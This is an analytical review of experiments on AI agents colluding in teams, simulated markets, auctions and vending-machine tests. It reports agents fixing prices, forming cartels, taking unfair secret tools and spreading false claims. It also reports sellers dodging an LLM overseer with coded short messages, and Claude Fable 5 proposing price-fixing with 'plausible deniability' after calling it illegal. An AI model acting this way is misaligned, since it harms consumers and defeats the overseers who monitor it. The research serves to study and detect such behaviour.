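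The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost either, so it uses whichever plausible cost makes the seller's regret lowest. When Hartline and colleagues audited the learning programs that had reached monopoly prices, they estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 with its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 with an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would pass if the regulator thought a cost of 0.3 was plausible. To close this loophole, the regulator would have to investigate real costs.

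A seller that prices badly without colluding can also fail the audit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang don't consider this a serious problem, because good pricing programs are widely available and a business has little reason to use a bad one. That is a reasonable position for a regulator, but it is less helpful to a researcher who wants to know whether LLM agents colluded, because these agents also make ordinary mistakes.

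The audit's guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 1, and the program chooses each at least 5% of the time. By the paper's formula, distinguishing a regret below 0.05 from one above 0.10 with 95% confidence could take about 290 million rounds. An experiment with LLM agents may last only 50 rounds. Researchers can avoid this by designing a task in which they know the reward for every choice.

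### Regret in a team

*Colosseum* measures collusion by its effects in teams of agents that are supposed to share a goal. Each task is a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP). Every agent controls certain choices, each with a finite list of options, and the joint reward F(x) is a sum of smaller rewards that depend on the combined choices x. After the agents act, the researchers can calculate the joint reward for a different combination of choices without running the agents again.

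The experiments use three environments. In Jira, named after a program for tracking software work, each agent claims at most one task. The team scores more for completing urgent tasks and less when an agent lacks the skills or time for its task, or when two agents claim the same one. In Hospital, agents that represent departments schedule patients, and a provisioner agent distributes supplies. In Meeting, the agents try to agree on times that suit as many participants as possible. The agents exchange messages for several rounds before they act.

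*Colosseum* scores the outcome in several ways:

- **Regret against the joint optimum** is F(x*) − F(x), where x* is the best combination of choices. If the researchers can't find the true optimum, they can use the result of a normal run as x*.
- **Per-agent regret** is the most that agent i could have added to its own reward rᵢ by changing only its own choice: δᵢ = max rᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x), where x₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's choices.
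- **Coalition advantage** is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. It is positive when the outsiders missed more than the members did.

Suppose agents A, B and C share a task, and A and B may be colluding. The table compares a normal run, a run in which A and B collude, and a run in which all three make mistakes.

| | Normal run | A and B collude | Everyone makes mistakes |
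|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A and B together | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| Reward of C | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Joint reward | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Regret against the joint optimum of 30 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The joint regret is 6 both when A and B collude and when everyone makes mistakes, so we can't use it to tell the two cases apart, but we can use the individual rewards. When A and B collude, they gain 2 while C loses 8, whereas everyone loses when everyone makes mistakes.

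Calculating coalition advantage requires more information. Suppose that in the collusive run, A and B each made their best choice given what the others did, but C could have earned 7 by taking a different task. A and B then have no regret and C has a regret of 3, so the coalition advantage is 3. But if A and B had left C with nothing better than 4, C's regret and the coalition advantage would both be 0, even though C still lost 8. Because this formula can make a coalition look harmless when it leaves its victim no better option, researchers should also report how each agent's reward changed from the normal run.

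### The secret-channel test

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and described it in neutral terms. They didn't ask the agents to collude or change their task. They ran 19 models on ten random versions of the task and compared the results with those from the same versions without the channel. In another set of runs, they told the two agents to maximise their combined reward. A separate model, GPT-5.4, scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

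| Compared with runs without the channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The abstract of *Colosseum* concludes that most models tend to collude when they get a secret channel, but the evidence for collusive actions is much weaker than this suggests. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but this count includes even the smallest increases, and about half the models would show an increase by chance. The average advantage across all models rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could well be zero.

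The messages did change, with the average collusion score rising by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). Part of this rise may come from the setting, since a conversation about who will take which task looks more suspicious in private than in public.

The researchers then tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the task, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because it had already shown a large increase, so the result justifies further tests but is not yet firm evidence. Larger models tended to gain less from the channel than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6, one of six models tested in all three environments, had a consistently low coalition advantage even when told to collude.

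### When messages and actions disagree

Across the 19 models, a larger rise in the collusion score was not associated with a larger rise in coalition advantage. With the channel alone, the correlation was −0.24, statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.4 was probably not unusually bad at scoring the transcripts. On 36 transcripts that three people also scored, it agreed with the human consensus about as well as a single person did, although it agreed less well on questions about attempts to influence agents on other channels.

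Some agents planned to collude but didn't follow through, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". Slides on an earlier version of *Colosseum* give Kimi-K2-Instruct and Kimi-K2-Thinking as examples. To check whether other agents were taking the best tasks first, the researchers let the colluding Kimi-K2-Instruct agents act before everyone else. The pair still gained little, and they didn't take better choices that were available.

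Colluders could also get in each other's way. When the researchers told them to claim authority over the other agents or trade favours with those agents, the coalition's own regret sometimes rose to more than two and a half times its usual level, because both members went for the same task. Failed plans like these do no immediate harm, but a more capable model might carry them out.

Other agents gained an advantage although their messages looked innocent. The slides give Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini as examples. Gemini's messages were short and factual. One, for instance, proposed taking a task because it was cheap and suited the agent's skills. *Colosseum* counts an advantage gained with innocent-looking messages as hidden collusion, but the label may be too strong. Two agents with an extra channel can also gain by avoiding duplicate work, which needn't hurt anyone. To show collusion,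 a researcher would have to show that the other agents lost as a result.

A coalition can also benefit without reducing the joint reward. In Hospital, the researchers told some coalitions to favour themselves. When the coalition included the provisioner, joint regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as in normal runs, so an auditor who looked only at the hospital's total performance would have noticed nothing. The coalition's own regret was 0.02 to 0.08, and it usually had an advantage over the other agents. When coalitions of departments without the provisioner tried to favour themselves covertly, their own regret was 0.20 to 0.32, because they controlled too little.

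In Meeting, hostile agents repeated a false claim that one participant was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it, but the joint reward changed less. Giving everyone a reliable record of that participant's availability reduced acceptance of the claim from 8 cases in 40 to none.

### Separating collusion from incompetence

The most useful control is a run with the same task version, models and instructions but no private channel. It shows how well the agents normally do, including their ordinary mistakes. *Colosseum* has this control, but the comparison can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication. An extra public channel that allows the same number of messages would help separate them.

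Researchers can also test whether the suspected partners depend on each other by replacing B with an agent that follows its normal instructions. If A still makes the same choices, it probably wasn't coordinating with B. If A gives up a task that was profitable only with B's help, coordination is a much better explanation than incompetence.

Another approach is to disrupt the suspected collusion and see whether the advantage shrinks. In one experiment, researchers told a pair of GPT-5.4-mini agents to collude. Another copy of the model read their private messages and told the whole team whenever it found them coordinating. The average coalition advantage across 40 versions of the task fell from 3.80 to 0.42, which suggests that the advantage came from private coordination and not from luck or greater skill.

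These tests are easier when researchers know which agents might be colluding, as they did in *Colosseum*. In a real system, they may have to search for the colluders. Six agents form 15 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of innocent pairs would flag 0.75 pairs on average even if nobody colluded. Most of the teams in *Colosseum* consisted of copies of one model. The tasks also had only a single step, so the experiments don't show how well these measures work when agents remember earlier tasks or when the harm appears much later.

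### Multi-agent tests in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. In late August 2026, Anderson found very little in them about groups of agents. The only multi-agent evaluations in any system card were some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5 and the Vending Bench Arena contest.

A capability test can show that agents work well together, but not whether they would use that ability against someone else. Anderson argues that tests of a single agent might reveal the same bad behaviour but can't show how it would develop in a group.

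Vending Bench Arena shows how useful group tests can be. Claude models in the test formed cartels and refused refunds, which Anthropic attributed to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

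## Collusion without communication in markets

Most of the evidence that programs can collude without exchanging messages comes from simulated markets. Early experiments used simple programs that learned to set prices by trial and error, and researchers later put LLM agents into the same markets.

### Learning to collude by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let copies of a learning program set prices against each other. The program uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of what each price seems to be worth in each situation. In the main experiment, a situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 cells.

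After each period the program updates one cell. Suppose it charged price a in situation s, earned a profit of π and moved to situation s′. The cell's new value is

Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old value + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the speed of learning, δ is the discount factor and the last term is the value of the best price in the new situation. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, a cell worth 6.00 rises to about 6.03 if the seller earns 0.30 and the best price in the next situation is worth 6.20. Because each value includes later profits, the table can record that a price cut pays today but costs more tomorrow.

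The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes it tries a random one. In the experiment the researchers examined most closely, at first it chooses every price at random. It still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, and 2% of the time after a million.

The two sellers offer slightly different products that cost them 1 per unit. If they competed, they would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. The programs that set their prices are given neither figure and are not instructed to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the average profit gain, on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly), was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the experiment they examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

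To find out what kept prices high, the researchers waited until two programs had settled and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The rival, still following its own table, cut its price in the next period. Both then gradually raised their prices again, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3 to 4%.

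After a small cut, the cheater lowered its price further as soon as it regained control, even though its rival's price was still high. A price that was simply drifting back to its old level wouldn't have fallen further, so the values in the cheater's table must have reflected the coming punishment. The programs never learned Friedman's threat to compete forever. A program that experiments will sooner or later cut its price by accident, and a permanent punishment would then keep both sellers competing forever.

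The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment requires. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than competitive profit. When δ was only 0.35, so that later losses counted for little, the profit gain fell to 0.16, and rounding prices to the 15 allowed values could account for up to 0.12 of that.

### Objections to the simulations

The programs learn very slowly. With average settings, they took 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation in seconds. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced programs can learn to collude much faster in the same market, although only in some runs.

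Another difficulty with training in a simulation is that a program learns to collude with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but even that could take years at one price change an hour. Eschenbaum and colleagues study the same weakness in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022). According to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), collusion breaks down when programs apply what they learned in training to the market.

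High prices may also mean that the programs failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak, whose programs held back output even more when they had no memory and so couldn't punish a rival. The programs Calvano and colleagues tested learned much better. About half of the pairs reached a Nash equilibrium, and on average a program lost only 0.2% by not responding perfectly to its rival.

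This is a good defence of those programs, but it doesn't apply to every simulation with high prices. The memoryless programs that Hartline and colleagues simulated also reached monopoly prices, but only because their estimates were bad. The 2025 review adds that Q-learning programs don't collude if they keep experimenting enough, and that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. Calvano's experiment is best read as proof that programs can collude tacitly, but it provides little evidence of how common this is.

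### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who studied competition among German petrol stations as pricing software spread. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* treats their results as empirical evidence of algorithmic collusion. Petrol is a likely product for such collusion because neighbouring stations sell nearly the same thing and display their prices publicly, where competitors can see them.

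But researchers can't identify the mechanism from field data as they can in a simulation. Calvano and colleagues note that firms rarely disclose what software they use, and nobody can force a station to cut its price and then inspect a neighboring station's program. A station may also earn more because its new software better predicts when drivers will pay more, which isn't collusion. The same problem affects a study by Adams and co-authors, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing.

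Prices at German stations change only about once an hour, so their programs are unlikely to have learned to collude from scratch, as Calvano's did. If the software did weaken competition, it probably used faster methods, prior training or rules that people wrote.

### LLM agents in the same market

An LLM needs no such training, because its training data already includes a lot of text about prices and competitors. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put LLM agents into Calvano's market for 300 periods at a time. In each period, an agent saw its own cost, sales and profits and both sellers' prices for up to 100 earlier periods. It also saw notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It was not told the formula for demand, or that its rival was a program. The researchers chose GPT-4 for the main experiment because it was the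 only one of five models that found the monopoly price when it had no competitor.

The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. In both, they told the agent that its top priority was to maximise long-run profit and encouraged it to explore different strategies. In one, the profit prompt, they added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, the sales prompt, they suggested risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

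Both prompts led to prices well above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to the higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to those of a monopoly. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods of some of the other runs, with profit gains calculated from the average profits.

| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (benchmark) | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 |
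| GPT-4, sales prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly (benchmark) | 1.92 | 33.8 | 1 |

Fish and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in February 2026 to see whether two years of progress had removed the effect. The effect remained, but GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt. The median profit of 29.2 is higher than the average, so a few poor runs probably pulled the average down.

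Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand changed randomly and when the products differed in quality. When one seller used the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt, both still charged more than competitive prices, but the seller with the sales prompt earned more. A firm that noticed this would have a reason to rewrite its prompt. The near-monopoly profits therefore depend on both firms using similar prompts and neither trying to improve its own.

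### Dividing two markets

Firms can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, two firms decide how much of each of two products to make. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. In the main version, each firm makes one product at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, each against a copy of itself.

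If the firms compete, both sell both products and each earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper product, as a monopolist, it earns 1,800. A firm that then re-enters the other market can earn an extra 200 for one round. By the threshold formula for repeated games, the market division holds if the discount factor δ is at least 200/(2,000 − 1,444), or 0.36, so even fairly impatient firms could sustain it.

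In one typical run, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the products completely. Agents that left a market never came back. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its competitive level. A perfect monopoly in each product would have reduced it to 67%.

Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood that the other firm would retaliate. A simpler explanation is that the agents followed ordinary business advice to concentrate on what they could make cheaply. This explanation is weaker for a run with costs of 49 and 50, where the agents still divided the markets although specialising saved them almost nothing. But nobody forced a firm back into the market it had left to see how its rival would react, so the inference about retaliation remains a guess. Many of the models divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough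 to hurt buyers.

Tacit collusion can also involve firms that don't compete with each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which an online platform and its sellers independently learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of LLM shopping agents. This harms consumers even though the platform and sellers have made no agreement.

### What the agent can see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which high prices are harder to sustain because the products are identical and the cheaper seller wins every customer. The researchers first ran seven conventional learning programs in all 28 possible pairings, for ten million periods each. Prices ended near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings.

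The most striking exception was a pair of UCB programs, which favour prices that have earned well or that they have rarely tried. Their prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest allowed price. Each program learned only from its own profits and could have earned more by changing its price, so this looks much more like failed learning than a cartel.

The researchers then tested LLM agents in several arrangements. In one, modelled on the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the agent set a price each period after reading the full record of past prices, including its rival's. Two such agents kept prices high even though the products were identical. In another, the agent read only a summary of past results and gave each possible price a probability. A computer then drew prices at random from these probabilities for 25 periods before the agent revised them. With two agents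 of this kind, prices moved towards the competitive level.

Bichler and colleagues suggest that an agent with the full record can easily recognise a shared high price and stick to it. An agent with a summary sees only that a high price earned little, so it shifts towards lower ones. They reproduced this behaviour with a simple search rule that keeps most of its earlier probabilities, favours prices that recently paid well and seldom tries higher ones. The two arrangements differ in what the agent reads, what it writes and how often it acts, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

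Some pairings of agents produced high prices without anything resembling an agreement. One agent could see the full record when it set its price each period, while its rival used probabilities and couldn't see the other's prices. The agent with the full record set a very high price, and its rival learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. Occasionally the first agent briefly cut its price to win some of them back, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost, so customers overpaid even though the two sellers were competing for them.

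Firms have a reason to adopt LLM agents in any case, because the agents earned more than slow conventional programs, partly by undercutting them while those programs were still experimenting. Most of this advantage disappeared against programs that also made full use of the rival's prices. Asking an LLM for a new price in every period is expensive, so sellers of cheap goods may prefer the arrangement with occasional updates, which is also more competitive.

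### Why the agents keep prices high

If LLM agents collude as Calvano's programs did, they should punish a rival that cuts its price. Fish and colleagues estimated how agents responded to each other's prices in the later part of each run. When a rival charged 0.10 less, an agent lowered its own price in the next period by about 0.01 with the profit prompt and about 0.002 with the sales prompt. Agents also changed their prices gradually, so a reaction lasted several periods. Fish and colleagues consider these responses consistent with a scheme of reward and punishment.

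Sellers respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, but the response seems too small to deter anyone. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and earn 32.7 each. Under the experiment's demand formula, a seller that cuts its price to 1.70 earns 35.5. If it keeps that price, the estimate for the profit prompt predicts that its rival will eventually settle at about 1.78. The seller that cut its price then earns 34.5, still more than the 32.7 it earned at 1.80. Agents may react more strongly to a sudden large cut than to the ordinary variation behind this estimate, but the estimate alone doesn't show that cutting prices is unprofitable.

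An agent may still keep its price high because it expects a harsher reaction than it would get. The agents' notes give this some support. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 sentences came from agents with the profit prompt.

An agent's written reasons may not affect what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they affected prices. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a plan to undercut the rival instead, the price fell by 0.038. They erased the notes in both cases, so that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The plans clearly affect prices, but the change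 is small next to the gap of 0.22 or more between the agents' prices and competitive ones. Worry about price wars, which appears in fewer than 1 in 300 sentences, is probably only part of the explanation for that gap.

Impatient sellers should find it harder to collude, so Fish and colleagues also changed the sales prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit. Average prices hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became more likely to mention price wars. This is only weak evidence against a calculated scheme, because anyone with a discount factor below 1 prefers earlier profit, including a seller patient enough to collude. An instruction to value next month's profit at half of this month's would have been more informative.

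Prices above the monopoly level are harder to explain as the result of careful calculation, because even a perfect cartel would earn more by lowering them. The agents that set them seem reluctant to cut prices, whether or not a cut would raise profits.

The agents might also be imitating their training data. Textbooks and court cases often describe price wars and cartels, and Fish and colleagues think it plausible that such texts influence LLMs, although nobody can yet trace a model's choice to particular documents. Lin and colleagues chose a market with two products partly because such markets seldom appear in published texts, and their agents still divided the market. This makes it less likely that the agents reproduced a memorised solution, but they could still have applied a general lesson, such as "avoid price wars" or "specialise".

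The wording of the prompt has the best-documented effect, since the researchers varied it directly. Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether a lower price than the competitor's would usually sell more, and all of them answered yes. The sales prompt therefore told the agents nothing new, but drew attention to the link between lower prices and higher sales.

Wording mattered even more in Fish and colleagues' repeated auction between two bidders who valued the item equally. Agents reminded that low bids cost less made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those reminded that high bids win more often bid almost the full value and made 0.6%. But wording can't fully explain high prices, because in the pricing market even the prompt that encouraged undercutting led to prices above the competitive level.

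The best explanation so far is that LLM agents are cautious about cutting prices, and this caution keeps prices high when each agent can see that the other isn't cutting either. We don't yet know whether they would also punish undercutting severely enough to deter it. Fish and colleagues can restart a run from any period, so they could repeat Calvano's test by forcing one LLM agent to undercut the other and measuring whether the cut is still profitable after the rival reacts.

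## Agreements among agents that can talk to each other

Sellers who can't talk to each other have to guess which of many possible high prices their rivals will settle on. If they can exchange messages, one of them can name a price and the others can accept it. They can also agree on what counts as cheating, promise not to do it and threaten to punish anyone who does. But these promises aren't binding, and the messages leave a record for investigators unless the agents disguise them.

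LLM agents often start discussing prices as soon as they can communicate, but it is harder to show that they profit from doing so. Similarly, the private channel in *Colosseum* changed what agents wrote more clearly than it changed what they gained. How much the experimenters encouraged collusion also matters, since an agent with a single goal, a narrow role and no legal way to do well may collude where an agent with different instructions would not.

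### What sellers do with a chat channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tests LLM agents as buyers and sellers in a continuous double auction, a format that stock exchanges use. Five sellers and five buyers traded lots of an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each round, every seller could name an asking price, every buyer could make a bid, and each agent could trade at most one lot. The auction paired the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the ask. The price was the average of the two, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 gave a price of $93.

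The researchers ran ten sessions in which each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and ten without messages. They didn't suggest fixing prices, but expected capable models to take the message channel as a hint to do so. In other sessions they added pressure from a chief executive, an overseer who read the messages, or both. All the sellers in this table ran on GPT-4.1.

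| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

When the sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher, more similar prices, but they held out for prices that buyers often refused. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests roughly 43 sales per session with messages and 79 without. If every agent had traded in every round at $90, the sellers would have earned a combined $1,500, more than twice what they earned in any condition. They tried to collude and probably hurt the buyers, but there is no sign that they gained. Profits varied so much between sessions that their apparent loss could be due to chance.

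Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with five lots for sale and five buyers, any price from $80 to $100 clears the market, so an average of $90.52 is weak evidence of collusion. The difference in average price between sessions with and without messages is better evidence, although the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini read each seller's private reasoning, without its messages, and score it for coordination from 1 to 4. Scores were higher when sellers could talk to each other. The model gave nearly the same scores when it read the same text again, but it could still be consistently wrong, and the researchers didn't compare its scores with human ones.

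Prices depended somewhat on which model the sellers used. Sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered their asking prices more readily to get a sale, and their average price was $88.63, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers facing the same mix of buyers. A mixed group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers averaged $89.37.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, covers more models but offers weaker evidence. Three sellers and three buyers submitted sealed bids over eight rounds and could send each other private messages. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning the best trade. Another model, o3, read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

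These percentages measure incriminating talk more than harm. In one game with the maximum score, a seller proposed a floor of $66 when the cost was $65, which would hardly have hurt a buyer. The post doesn't compare these games with ones in which nobody could talk, so it can't show how much the messages raised prices. o3 was also one of the contestants.

Some of the agreements were between a seller and a buyer. Claude Opus 4 arranged to ask $40 while the buyer bid $64, so that they would trade at the midpoint of $52. The extreme offers made the auction likely to pair them. Such an agreement shuts out rivals, but it also resembles ordinary bargaining, in which a buyer and a seller settle on a price in private.

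Neither experiment told agents to collude, and in both an agent could make money by competing. But the forum post's instructions came closer to inviting collusion, because they told each agent that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that a separate system handled risk checks. An agent could reasonably conclude that complying with the law was not its job. The post proposes testing an explicit order to obey competition law, but this had not yet been done.

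### Pressure and oversight

In the sessions with pressure, Agrawal and colleagued added a message from the seller's chief executive. It warned that management was tracking each seller's average sale price and would decommission any that failed to keep healthy margins. Under this pressure, sellers coordinated from the start. One opened by advising the others that "buyers may move up if we don't undercut each other too quickly". By the tenth round of one session, nobody was buying, but a seller was praising "seller unity" for the high asking prices.

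The message rewarded a high average price, not a high profit. A seller could keep its average high by refusing to sell at low prices, even if it sold almost nothing and no other seller cooperated. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may have kept prices high without colluding. The rise to $96 is therefore mainly evidence that the agents followed the order. Their messages show that they were also willing to organise others to help.

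The overseer was another LLM agent, which read the sellers' messages every round and scored them from 1 to 4. The sellers knew about the overseer, and their instructions warned that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. If the overseer gave a 4, every seller could send messages of at most five characters for the rest of the session. Some then sent a downward arrow, a tilde or the word "wait". Another seller planned to "appear open to information sharing" without "signaling collusion or price fixing".

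Oversight alone brought the average price down to $86.24. When sellers also received the chief executive's message, oversight had almost no effect on price. Sellers faced one threat for colluding and another for selling cheaply, and they responded mostly to the second. They could also keep their own prices high without long messages. An overseer that reads only messages can disrupt an agreement, but it can't correct an instruction that gives every seller the same reason to refuse low prices.

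### Accepting an unfair advantage

The auction sellers were given a channel automatically, but Zeng and Rudzicz let agents choose whether to accept a secret tool. An agent that accepted picked a partner, who also had to agree, and refusing carried no penalty. One tool was the private channel already described, and the other gave the two partners a strategic hint.

The study used two games, Liar's Bar and Cleanup. In Cleanup, agents collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. An agent can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. Two allies can agree to freeze everyone but each other so they can take more of the apples.

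Most of the twelve models accepted an offer of a tool described as secret and unfair, but accepting didn't always lead to an alliance. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hint, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner at least 95% of the time, and Claude refused every invitation. As a result, only 3% of the hint offers to GPT-4.1 led to a working alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the description without changing the tool. The table shows how often six of the models accepted the private channel. In the "no designer" version, the offer no longer came from the game's designer.

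| Model | Secret and unfair | Neutral | No designer | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An ethical warning stopped nearly all the larger models from accepting an offer. Qwen2.5-72B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 refused when the offer was labelled unfair but accepted when it was described neutrally. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that an attacker has no reason to tell an agent that a tool is unfair.

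Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't accept neutral offers of secret tools simply because they accept anything that sounds harmless. When the researchers offered them benign analysis and guidance tools in the same neutral style, they accepted at most 37% of the time, compared with 49 to 100% for the secret tools. They may have valued the secret tools because these offered a bigger advantage.

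In another control, the offer described the tools as fair and available to every player. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them every time, so it did distinguish fair tools from unfair ones when the description made the difference clear. Claude refused the fair tools too, so its refusal of the unfair ones may reflect a reluctance to take extra tools in a game as much as a concern for fairness.

The instructions also mattered. When the researchers removed the order to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. Acceptance rates didn't change for the eight models with openly available weights. This experiment offers the section's best evidence of willingness to collude, because agents could refuse without penalty and the baseline offer made clear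 what they were accepting. Acceptance of the neutral offer is more ambiguous, because an agent that gets a private channel from the game's designer may reasonably think that using it is within the rules.

Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to see what agents did with the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners with a channel cut their rate of challenges from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. About three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the outsiders nearly stopped cleaning and freezing others, and their scores levelled off while the partners kept earning.

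These agents worked out their own terms over the channel. The results with the hint are weaker evidence of voluntary coordination, because in Liar's Bar the hint was for partners not to challenge each other. Stronger models may use such tools differently, but in these games even small models used a private channel to gain an advantage.

### Cartels between vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email, trade with and pay each other. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there and recruited all three competitors. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model was told in the vending test to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance", and that it worked out that it was in a simulation.

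Anderson reports that Anthropic blamed part of the misconduct on its own training. *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a summary of that model's release, says that the business training of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had inadvertently encouraged dishonesty, so Anthropic changed that training. Opus 4.8 then earned less, negotiated worse and was easier to scam.

The change removed most of the deception, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it by comparing releases because other parts of the training may also have changed.

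Price-fixing increased again with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and after adjusting for this, it still wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

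In its written reasoning during one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it later proposed it anyway as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect the behaviour than on how much harm it would do. A few runs aren't enough to tell whether that's true, and the model also knew that its customers weren't real.

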